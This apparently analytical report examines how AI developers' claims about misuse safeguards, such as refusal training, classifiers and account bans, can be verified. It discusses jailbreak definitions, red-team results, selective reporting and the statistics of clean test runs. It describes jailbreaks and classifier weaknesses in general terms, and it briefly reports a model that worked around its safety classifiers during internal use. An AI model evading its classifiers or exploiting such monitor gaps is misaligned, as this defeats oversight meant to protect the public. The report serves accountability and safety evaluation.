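# Verifying AI developers' claims about misuse safeguard robustness

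## Misuse safeguards, the claims made for them, and who can check

Misuse safeguards are the measures an AI developer uses to stop people from getting seriously harmful help from its models, such as with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, use separate programs to screen its inputs and outputs, and restrict who may have an account. The robustness of these safeguards is how well they withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. Developers describe the safeguards and their robustness in system cards, the reports they publish with a new model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Since 2025, they have cited the safeguards as the reason certain models are safe to release, though most of the evidence comes from the developers themselves.

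Safeguards of this kind work only while the developer runs the model on machines it controls. Anyone who has the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can easily disable the safeguards, as Stein-Perlman notes in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025). Theft and open release of weights are therefore a separate problem.

### One request, followed through the stack

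Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026, for help with a respiratory virus experiment that keeps failing. The person may be a student, but the same help would also serve someone making a weapon, so such work is known as dual-use and OpenAI restricts it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has enough detail to trace what happens next.

The first obstacle to misuse is the model itself, which OpenAI trained on examples that include threat scenarios so that it declines or answers harmlessly. This refusal training sometimes fails, and OpenAI does not rely on it alone. On the company's own test prompts about dual-use biology, roughly one answer in eleven was unsafe.

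If the model starts to answer, an activation classifier tracks the numerical activity inside it as it writes. When the pattern looks like the beginning of a harmful answer, the service stops sending text to the user until another check has settled whether the answer is harmful. A two-stage monitor runs at the same time. First, a fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Then a "safety reasoner", a model trained for the job, places the answer in OpenAI's taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk part.

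Even if the text gets past these safeguards, the attempt may still count against the account. Repeated attempts can push the account over a risk threshold. Automated systems, and in some cases people, then review the account, and OpenAI may apply stricter blocking to it, suspend it or ban it. This layer is important because OpenAI's working assumption is that a would-be weapon maker needs repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so one leaked answer matters less than a long run of them.

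The last layer relaxes restrictions for users at life-science organisations that OpenAI has vetted, so the same question may get an answer if one of them asks it. Monitoring continues for these users, and the most dangerous categories stay blocked.

A product's safeguard stack is the full set of misuse safeguards that act together on it. The stack can differ between users. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family as Sol, runs without the activation classifiers. A deployed configuration is the exact combination of model version, safeguards, thresholds and account settings that serves a given user.

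Other developers design their safeguards differently. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 flag a request, for example, Anthropic passes it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. It also keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. On the day it launched Fable 5, Anthropic also launched Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of vetted users.

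The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts misuse safeguards into three types. System safeguards limit what someone with access can extract, access safeguards keep people out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time. Maintenance safeguards are easy to overlook because they don't process requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose maintenance includes paying outsiders to report vulnerabilities and retraining its classifiers every 24 hours.

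Developers layer safeguards for defence in depth, so that if one fails, the others may still succeed (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). How much protection this adds depends on whether the layers fail separately. If the same trick fools both the model and the monitor, the two layers protect against it no better than one would. For this reason, OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

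### Jailbreaks and red teams

A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) grades jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers would have blocked only out of caution. A narrow harmful one unlocks some specific dangerous behaviour. A universal one works across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because an attacker who has one does not need to look for others.

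The definition of a "universal" jailbreak varies. Clymer and colleagues require that the jailbroken model answer just as it would with no restrictions. In its outside testing, OpenAI first counted any attack that drew prohibited output on multiple examples, then checked whether the attack held up over long tasks. The strength of a developer's claim to have found no universal jailbreak therefore depends on which definition it used.

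Most of what anyone knows about the robustness of safeguards comes from red-teaming, a form of testing where people or programs try to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would.

### Four kinds of claim

"Our safeguards are robust" can mean several things, and evidence that would sink one of them may leave another untouched.

The weakest claim a developer can make is that a safeguard exists. In 2025 xAI stated that it had "deployed filters" against abuse related to biological and chemical weapons. Stein-Perlman objected that the company did not explain what the filters were or how good they were. A critic could refute such a claim only by showing that the safeguard is missing, or switched off on some product or for some accounts. But xAI's wording is so loose that its claim is very hard to refute, since almost any program that screens text would count as a filter.

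Claims about procedure are more definite. OpenAI reports that four private red-teaming organisations tested GPT-5.6's safeguards over more than a month, and that it spent over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Contracts, access logs and computing records could disprove these statements. A new jailbreak would not, because a company can run every test it reports and still release a model with weak safeguards.

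Developers also claim that a safeguard performs at a stated level. OpenAI reports 94.8% recall for its biology monitoring system, meaning that the system flagged 94.8% of the risky material in a test set. To refute that figure, a critic would have to test the same configuration on a comparable test set and get a clearly lower number. Finding a quite different set of prompts on which the monitor does badly would not refute the figure, but it would be a good reason to doubt that the figure carries over to real use. Some statements that look like performance claims only report an event. Anthropic wrote at the launch of Fable 5 that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. This describes only what had happened by then, so a universal jailbreak found later would not refute it.

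The claim that matters most to the public is that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI says its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", a claim that no single observation contradicts. In the same system card, OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its testing and expected to find more like them. OpenAI still judged the risk low enough for general release. That judgment is consistent with the findings, because account bans, the labour of finding a jailbreak and the difficulty of the rest of an attack might together keep the danger small. But the word "sufficiently" doesn't specify a standard that a critic could use to dispute the judgment.

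Clymer and colleagues sketch how a developer could argue that its misuse safeguards are adequate. The developer commits to keeping expected harm below a threshold, which it could express in deaths per year or in money. It then writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A critic can challenge the argument's premises one at a time: the test requests must resemble those real attackers would make, the red-teamers must be more capable, on average, than the novices they stand in for, and the safeguards tested must be no stronger than those in the product. If any of these premises is false, the argument fails, though the risk might still happen to be low.

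### What the developer knows and others do not

Information asymmetry exists between two parties when one has information that is relevant to a decision the other has to make, and the other cannot get it with reasonable effort or expense. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release is the less informed party, as is a hospital deciding whether to trust a product.

A developer knows, first of all, which tests its safeguards failed. OpenAI describes the safeguards chapter of the GPT-5.6 card as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which contains further details that the company considers unsuitable for disclosure. The card includes some failures, but readers cannot tell what share of them it includes.

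OpenAI states that its enforcement thresholds vary between products and will keep changing, but it does not state how suspicious a conversation must look before the system blocks it or how many blocked attempts lead to a ban.

The developer also sees the traffic. Anthropic could report that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions because Anthropic can count the sessions. Outsiders cannot count them, and they cannot tell how many of the flagged requests were attacks. (How many attacks got through unnoticed is something the developer does not fully know either. That is ignorance on both sides, and disclosure would not cure it.)

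Finally, products change after launch. In August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026), but it still barred dual-use work such as virology. The same month OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT and left the July version running in Codex, its coding product, so one name covered two models. Both companies made these changes public, but an outsider would ordinarily have no way to notice a small shift in a classifier's threshold.

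Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Publishing failed tests and exact thresholds would help attackers, so full disclosure cannot be the remedy.

A hidden fact, such as the result of a test run in May, is already settled when the developer makes its claim. Hidden conduct is what the developer does, or stops doing, where others cannot watch. Stein-Perlman raised this second concern in 2025, when he judged some companies' protections adequate if enabled but found it unclear whether the companies applied them all the time. In a milder case, Fable 5 at first gave degraded answers on some AI research without telling the user. Anthropic made the intervention visible after an outcry, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The intervention made the product more restrictive rather than weakening a safeguard, but users would have had just as much trouble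 noticing a weakened one. A duty to disclose can deal with hidden facts on the day of release, but hidden conduct requires ongoing monitoring.

Few outsiders can check these claims. The UK institute tests models that developers agree to give it. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that both companies might stop giving it access. OpenAI, at least, did not stop. By December the institute had put GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra through its hardest hacking test, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). But such tests measure what a model can do, not whether its safeguards would stop an ordinary user from doing it with the model's help. The same is true of the tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, for which OpenAI switched off its biology filters so that the testers could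 see the model's full abilities.

### When release came to depend on safeguards

This mattered less until the spring of 2025, because developers relied on an inability argument. They said their models could not give serious help with a weapon, so it hardly mattered whether someone could trick them into trying. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had predicted that early safety cases would make this argument, and that it would stop working because models would eventually cross the thresholds. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also distinguished the inability argument from one that relies on control measures.

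Developers changed their safety argument within a few months. By August 2025, according to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and all pointed to safeguards rather than a lack of capability. At first the safeguards were a precaution. When OpenAI activated them for GPT-5, it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

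In 2026 it became clear that decisions to release the most capable models depended on misuse safeguards. Anthropic held back its first Mythos-class model in April because of what it could do in cyberattacks, but in June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Nobody argued that Fable 5 was less capable. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that its safeguards reroute riskier requests to weaker models, and that Anthropic lifted some of them for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI followed in September with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's risk framework, and explained that the company had delayed parts of the release to strengthen the protections. Two days later OpenAI released the model broadly, and OpenAI's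 *Safety overview* (2026) listed greater resistance to jailbreaks among the main points. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) said that Fable's safeguards are what "allows us to make it available to all users".

Inability claims were not easy to check either, and Stein-Perlman had argued that the companies' published evaluations did not support them. But inability is a property of the model, so a tester can remove the safeguards, measure what the model can do, and get a result that stays roughly valid until the model changes or people find better ways to use it. A safeguard stack is a running service that the developer can change at any time, and attackers adapt to it. The consequences of a mistake also differ. A jailbreak is of little use if the model really cannot help build a weapon, but if it can, the safeguards may be the main barrier to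 misuse.

Fable 5 showed within days how much now depends on such claims. Amazon researchers found a way past its safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. On June 12 the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. It restored access for the general public on July 1, after training a new classifier. Anthropic did not dispute that the bypass worked, but considered it minor because much weaker models could do the same things. The company also observed that the industry had no agreed way to measure how much a bypass matters.

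### Two ways to write a rule

A law about safeguards can regulate what a developer does (a process requirement) or what its safeguards achieve (an outcome requirement). A process requirement could, for example, oblige a developer, before release, to state what its safeguards must prevent, have outsiders test them, document the evidence and schedule regular reassessment. These steps are condensed from those the AI Security Institute recommends as good practice. An outcome requirement could oblige a developer to keep the expected harm from misuse below a threshold T, as in the safety case of Clymer and colleagues. Compliance with a process requirement depends on whether claims about procedure are true, while compliance with an outcome requirement depends on claims about performance or remaining risk. The two therefore differ in their verification burden, which is the information, access, skill,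 time and repetition that a checker needs to decide whether a developer has complied.

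## What developers' own red-team reports show

Anyone checking a claim about safeguards has to start with what the developer has published. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, proposes a way to organise this evidence, with five steps for developers to follow and a template to fill in. Readers can use the same steps equally well as questions for assessing a finished report.

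1. What must the safeguards achieve? The developer should turn its policies into requirements, so that a ban on cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them. It should add which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
2. Which safeguards will do this? The developer lists them, though it need not share commercially sensitive details with everyone.
3. What is the evidence that they are sufficient? It can come from red-teaming of the whole stack or of single parts, from fixed sets of test prompts, or from automated attacks. Outsiders should either gather some of it or assess what the developer gathered.
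4. How will the developer keep checking? Safeguards that hold at launch may fail later, as people find new jailbreaks.
5. Do the evidence and the plan together show that the safeguards meet the requirements? The developer should write down its reasoning, let outsiders criticise it, and publish a version with redactions where necessary.

### OpenAI on GPT-5.6

The GPT-5.6 system card of July 2026 answers part of the first question well. OpenAI names three cyber catastrophes that it wants to prevent: an intrusion into industrial control systems, an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar break-in at international banks. It names the likely attackers, from mid-tier states down to small groups who attack poorly defended targets in bulk. It also states its main assumption, which is that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges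 with the model. An attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would face steeply rising costs, which is why OpenAI concentrates on universal ones. (The company has kept up the practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, also begins its safeguards chapter with threat modelling.)

OpenAI concedes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" to discover one. The UK institute often needed only hours, though it had more access than an attacker would have. The card doesn't quantify the effort OpenAI wanted to impose, so there is no way to tell whether the safeguards met that aim.

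The card describes each layer of the safeguard stack, which answers the second question except for the thresholds, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Most of the points a reader could usefully dispute concern the evidence.

The 700,000 GPU hours of automated search are hours on an Nvidia A100 chip or its equivalent, and a thousand such chips would take about a month to do that much work. The figure shows that OpenAI tried hard, but an inefficient search can use a lot of computing without finding much. In its next system card, OpenAI reports 200,000 hours for part of its testing and explains that its newer attack programs are more efficient.

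OpenAI scored the jailbreaks it found using CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. The attack success rate is the share of these tasks that an attacker can complete with the model while getting past every safeguard, over hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.6% of the tasks without a jailbreak and 83.0% under the best universal jailbreak from the search. Some jailbreaks make a model less capable, but this one hardly did, so it would have been valuable to anyone who could get it past the other layers of safeguards. With blocking on, the jailbreak's success rate was 10.0%. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards in response, and the same attack's success rate fell to 0%.

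The 0% therefore applies to a single attack that OpenAI knew about and had just worked to stop, and any competent fix should produce that result. OpenAI gives no success rate for modified versions of the attack and does not state how much of the search it ran after the fix. CyberGym contains only cyber tasks, so the result is not evidence about biology.

The 10.0% figure is arguably a more sensible starting point than 0% for estimating how well a new attack would work. It is what the best attack from a very large search achieved against safeguards whose builders had not yet seen it, and the next person to invent a jailbreak will be in much the same position. The true figure for a new attack could be lower, since the fixes may have made other attacks harder too, or higher if the new attack is better.

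The monitor's recall was 94.8% for biology but only 80.6% for cyber, so it missed about one in twenty risky biology cases and one in five risky cyber cases. OpenAI built the test sets from borderline or plausibly dangerous conversations in real traffic, conversations that its investigators particularly wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour not seen in real use. Experts checked the examples, which OpenAI had deliberately made difficult.

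Recall depends heavily on that mixture. A monitor that catches 99% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones would have a recall of about 95% on a test set where 90% of cases are easy, but about 80% on a set that is half easy and half hard. These numbers are close to OpenAI's two figures, so the gap between biology and cyber could come from the monitor, the test sets, or both. Real attacks might be easier to spot than OpenAI's deliberately hard examples. But a conversation from real traffic can enter the test set only if a person or system noticed it, so the best-disguised attacks are left out. OpenAI does not give the size of the sets or the false-alarm rate alongside the recall. Recall is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%.

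In the same table, OpenAI reports results for its monitoring system, which checks both the user's prompt and the model's answer. On the cyber set, recall was 74.9% for prompts, 79.8% for answers and 80.6% overall. If these scores cover the same cases, which seems likely from the table but isn't stated there, then the two checks mostly miss the same cases and together provide little more protection than one. Checking prompts added less than one percentage point to checking answers, whereas two checks that failed independently would together have caught about 95% of cases.

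OpenAI also writes that its cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. This figure includes blocks that OpenAI acknowledges affect some harmless users. The increase could come from stopping more attackers, from blocking more legitimate users such as security engineers, or from both.

The card reports that Sol, relying on its own refusals without any monitor, answered safely slightly less often than GPT-5.5 on test prompts about severe biological harm (94.3% against 95.8%). The share of harmless biology questions that the model did not refuse rose from 91.7% for GPT-5.5 to 98.9% for Sol.

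For continued checking, OpenAI promises automated red-teaming throughout deployment and a rapid response team, but sets no schedule. Whether the product stays the same as the one it tested is a separate problem. The card is weakest on the fifth question because it gives no threshold for "sufficient". Readers cannot tell from the public summary whether a cyber recall of 70% would have stopped the release, or an attack success rate of 10% if the fix had not worked. The internal Safeguards Report may contain the answers.

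### From 59% to 91.5%

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement where the requests came from.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test whose cyber results exactly match both figures in the announcement. OpenAI had attacker models write a fixed set of prompts, instructing them to jailbreak earlier GPT models. It then ran those prompts against each model with the production safeguards switched off.

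| Share of attacks refused | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

OpenAI warns in the card that low scores for the older models are expected, because the prompts were "designed to jailbreak earlier models", and that these scores do not represent performance on real traffic. OpenAI left this warning out of the announcement.

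A test like this would favour the newer model even if the newer model were no better. If two models each fail on an unrelated 10% of all possible attack prompts, and a tester collects prompts that defeat the older model and runs them against both, the older model will refuse none of them and the newer one about 90%. If the tester had started with prompts that defeat the newer model, the result would have been reversed. OpenAI's set is less extreme, since Sol still refused 59% of the cyber prompts, but it is biased in the same direction. OpenAI's confidence intervals (53.9% to 64.1% for Sol and 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra) don't account for this bias, because they cover only the chance variation from using a limited number of prompts, not how OpenAI chose them.

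The biology rows show how much the choice of prompts can matter. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% of the severe biology prompts in this test, but answered safely 94.3% of the time on the severe biology prompts in OpenAI's ordinary refusal test. Both figures appear in the Astra card and are correct, but neither is a general refusal rate for the model.

A model trained on an attacker's prompts may refuse more prompts from the same attacker because they look familiar. To limit this further bias, OpenAI took half the prompts in each set from an attacker model that it had not used to generate training data. The table doesn't separate the two halves, but even if Astra refused every prompt in the familiar half of the cyber set, it must have refused 83% of the other half to average 91.5%. Memorised attacks therefore cannot explain most of Astra's score. The precaution doesn't address the bias in the imagined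 example, because the held-out attacker received the same instruction to defeat past GPT models.

Astra is probably more robust than Sol, but the 32-point jump in the announcement is a poor measure of the improvement, and the card has better evidence elsewhere. On the ordinary refusal test, unsafe answers to severe biology prompts fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, while refusals of harmless biology questions rose only from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI also tested the models with attackers that adapt over a conversation, and counted a model as successful only if it withstood all of a given number of attacks. This is much harder than refusing a single prompt, since a model that refuses 91.5% of attempts would survive ten independent ones only about 41% of the time. Astra did better on this test than earlier models, against attackers that OpenAI describes as quite different from those it used in training. In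 SecureBio's outside test of the safeguarded models, the share of biology requests refused, among those that should be, rose more modestly, from 66.2% to 82.9%.

The figures in the table were measured with the classifiers and monitors off, so they don't estimate what gets through to users. OpenAI tested the whole stack more extensively than it had for GPT-5.6. It ran known jailbreaks against Astra and then systematic variations on them, which the 0% result for GPT-5.6 had not covered. Neither produced a working exploit on ExploitBench, another cyber benchmark. Searches for new techniques found further jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI took measures against these, but it does not report how many jailbreaks it found or how well those jailbreaks worked.

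### What Anthropic and Google report

In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic compares the safeguarded product, Fable 5, with Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that takes over when a classifier flags a request. OpenAI's two cards do not emphasise this kind of evidence. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers recognised the cyber work and passed it to that model.

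This is good evidence that the classifiers notice cyber work when nobody is trying to hide it. But people who write benchmark tasks don't normally disguise them, so the comparison cannot show how well the classifiers catch disguised work. The bypass that Amazon researchers found a few days after launch was a failure to catch disguised work. Anthropic's evidence on this kind of failure comes from internal and external red-teaming, which it reports separately.

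Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) separates coverage evaluations from adversarial robustness in its chapter on misuse safeguards. The chapter explains how Google judges the severity of a jailbreak before it discusses particular harms. Both parts have headings for cyber, but the coverage headings also include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the robustness headings add only chemical and biological harm. There may be a good reason for the difference, but someone who read only a summary saying "the safeguards were tested for robustness" might assume that those tests included radiological and nuclear weapons.

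No one can rank the companies from these reports. OpenAI's refusal rates and Anthropic's comparison between products measure different things, and even two refusal rates would be comparable only if they came from the same prompts.

### True statements, selectively chosen

Nothing in the reports suggests that any of these figures is false. Anyone with the test log could expose a false figure, such as a reported success rate of 0% when the log showed 4%. A selective statement is harder to catch because it agrees with the log. To detect the selection, a checker has to know which other results the developer could have reported and what the developer decided before it had any results.

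Some of those decisions concern which harms to count. Anthropic published a list of the cyber harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and are not meant to stop. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the list divides activity into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The safeguards block prohibited use, which includes ransomware, and high-risk dual use, which includes penetration testing and exploit development. The list is useful to a checker because it defines in advance what counts as a failure. But if an attacker gets real benefit from help that Anthropic classes as low-risk, the safeguards have still worked as intended and no robustness figure changes.

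Red-team results also depend on the developer's criteria for a jailbreak and its severity. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic answered that this was not a real jailbreak. The two sides can agree on what the model wrote and still disagree about whether it was a jailbreak. OpenAI states in the Astra card that four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreaks that met its criteria. To meet them, a jailbreak had to elicit behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then rated its severity by how much of the model's ability it preserved. These criteria are reasonable given OpenAI's view that attackers need long runs of help. But the result is narrower than a finding of no jailbreaks at all, and people tend to leave out the criteria when they repeat it.

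A person or program also has to decide whether each answer was harmful, and a grader that attackers can fool may record a harmful answer as safe. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 card that in its hardest conversational test, both the model and the grader must withstand every attack. CyberGym and ExploitBench avoid much of this problem because the attacker either completes the task or doesn't. But their scores don't count partial help, so an answer that takes a competent attacker most of the way to an exploit scores the same as a refusal.

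OpenAI found an attack, fixed the weakness, tested again and reported 0%. Any developer that repeats this cycle and stops once its known attacks fail will end with 0%, however many undiscovered jailbreaks remain. A long search that finds nothing new after the last fix would be better evidence, although how much better is a statistical question.

Failures that never reach the public are the hardest to assess. OpenAI reports a 0% success rate for the best universal jailbreak against GPT-5.6 but does not say how many it found, so readers can't tell whether that figure covers all of them or only one of many. Reports can also leave out failures in early versions once a developer has fixed them. SecureBio (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, disclosed that an early variant of that model, running without its system classifiers, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological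 screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused them all, and variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. A table of launch results alone would not have shown the early variant's failure.

### The case for self-reporting

Developers can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that they have better access than anyone else. Only OpenAI could switch off the blocking and find that the jailbreak left the model's abilities intact, and nobody could interpret the 10.0% result without that 83.0% result. When testing Astra, its red-teamers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which ordinary attackers cannot. When people with those advantages fail to find a jailbreak, it is stronger evidence that the safeguards are robust than when outsiders fail after the same amount of work.

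The companies also publish unflattering results, which suggests that they don't write these reports only to impress. OpenAI disclosed GPT-5.6's weaker biology refusals, its 80.6% cyber recall and the universal jailbreaks that the UK institute kept finding. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 cooperates with misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, and that in rare cases the model worked around safety classifiers during internal use. OpenAI's headline about Astra was on cyber, the category in which Astra scored lowest and improved least, when it could have advertised a rise from 10.3% to 98.2% in severe biology.

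These disclosures make deliberate deception less likely, and they are good evidence about the failures they describe. They are weaker evidence about anything else, since a company can disclose the failures it considers tolerable and omit others. A developer's superior access is a reason to believe that the developer knows how robust its safeguards are, but because disclosure can be selective, it is not a reason to believe that readers of the system card know too.

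Secrecy is easiest to justify for attack methods and blocking thresholds. But much of the missing information would be of little use to an attacker: the size of the recall test sets, the false alarm rate, Astra's score on the held-out half of the prompts, the number of universal jailbreaks found, and the result that would have delayed the release. For details that are dangerous, developers could still follow the institute's advice to share the full justification with outside reviewers and publish a redacted version. OpenAI already does something similar with its detailed biological attack scenarios, which it withholds from the public but has shown to selected third parties for feedback. It could show them a list of failed tests on the same terms.

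## How much a test without a successful attack proves

A long search that finds no new jailbreak supports some claims about a product's safeguards much better than others.

One confirmed attack refutes the claim that no such attack exists, but no finite number of failed attacks proves it, because the next one might work. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that all of computer security has this asymmetry, since whether a system is secure depends on what will happen at some unspecified time in the future. Critics who predict that attackers will break a safeguard, without saying when, benefit from the same vagueness, because they can always answer that it hasn't happened yet.

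The attack does have to be genuine. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic rejected the hacker's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 after concluding that some of the text had not come from the model and that the rest was general information already in public sources. Even a genuine attack may not disprove a claim. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Anthropic called the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". If that description is correct, Anthropic's statement that testers had found no universal jailbreak was still true.

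Herley's argument applies to claims with no time limit. A developer can avoid the problem by making a claim about effort, for example that a skilled team needs at least 200 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. Test results can count for or against this claim. If testers find three separate jailbreaks in 600 hours, the best estimate of the average is 200 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70 to 970. If they find none, they get only a lower limit on the average, which rises as they keep searching without success.

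### The arithmetic of clean runs

If every attempt at a jailbreak has the same small chance p of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The highest value of p still plausible after n failures is the one that makes this chance 5%, since with any higher p, n failures in a row would be less likely than that. That value is very close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

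After 300 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 1% or as low as zero, and the test cannot distinguish between the two. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100).

| Clean trials | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of any success in 100 attempts at that rate | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
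| 300 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 58,000 | 0.005% | 0.5% | 5% |

A regulator might want to know how much testing would show that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding even once. As the last row shows, the success rate per attempt would have to be below about 0.005%, and supporting that claim takes about 58,000 trials without a successful attack. For the same 5% limit, the tester always needs about 58 times as many trials as the attacker will make attempts. Automated testing can reach such numbers, but human red-teamers usually can't.

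Counting hours is more natural for human testers. Suppose discovery is memoryless, so the chance of finding a jailbreak in the next hour doesn't depend on how long the search has already lasted. If the average discovery time is M hours, the chance of finding nothing in 600 hours is e^(−600/M). This falls below 5% when M is less than 200, so 600 team-hours without a jailbreak support an average discovery time of at least 200 hours. But if the average is 200 hours, twenty attackers who each work for ten hours, or 200 hours in total, have a 63% chance of finding at least one jailbreak between them.

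By the same calculation, the 1,000 hours of Anthropic's bounty for Fable 5 support the claim that a successful attack takes at least 330 hours to find on average. Anthropic also reported that the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own staff had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. If the total was 3,000 hours, the lower limit on the average rises to 1,000 hours. A thousand users could together spend that long searching in one hour on launch day.

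### A limit in dollars

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of searching for attacks in dollars. They combined known techniques into a pool of attacks and tested 1,000 random combinations against four models. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemistry. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. They found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and concluded with 95% confidence that finding one would cost at least $14,200, if one exists.

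This limit comes from the rule of three, so it depends on how much testing the group did. The report gives the same $14,200 for Fable 5 and Sol in every domain and for Grok and Gemini in biology. The random search found nothing in any of these cases, so the tie isn't evidence that the models are equally robust. The $14,200 is also a lower limit on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay less. If the average were exactly $14,200 and earlier failures didn't affect the chance of success, someone with $1,420 would still have nearly a 10% chance of succeeding.

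Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random draws from a pool of more than 100 million combinations is compatible with a success rate of 0.3%, or about 300,000 universal jailbreaks in the pool. FAR.AI warned in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that its result is "not a certificate of safety".

### When the assumptions fail

These limits hold only if the trials are independent, the testers resemble the real attackers, the system does not change and the grader recognises successful attacks.

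Trials are not independent if many of them are versions of the same idea. If 300 prompts are 30 ideas with ten wordings each, and the wordings of each idea tend to succeed or fail together, then n is closer to 30 and the limit is about 10% instead of 1%. Timm and colleagues make a similar correction when they estimate costs from the jailbreaks they found, by counting near-duplicates as little more than one discovery.

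Testers may also be less skilled than attackers, or have a different mix of skills. If one person in a hundred can break a certain safeguard, a team of 50 has a 60% chance of including nobody who can. How testers divide their time also matters. If an attack takes 50 hours of groundwork, sixty people with ten hours each won't find it, despite their combined 600 hours, but one persistent attacker might. The memoryless assumption fails in such cases.

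A change to the system raises doubts about all the earlier trials. If a fix stops one attack and leaves the other safeguards unchanged, earlier failed attacks are still some evidence that those safeguards work. But retraining a classifier can introduce new vulnerabilities, so the cautious approach is to restart the count of failed attacks after each change. Bounties can have the same problem when they test a system before deployment, because it may change before release. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), for example, invited researchers to attack classifiers that the company had not yet deployed.

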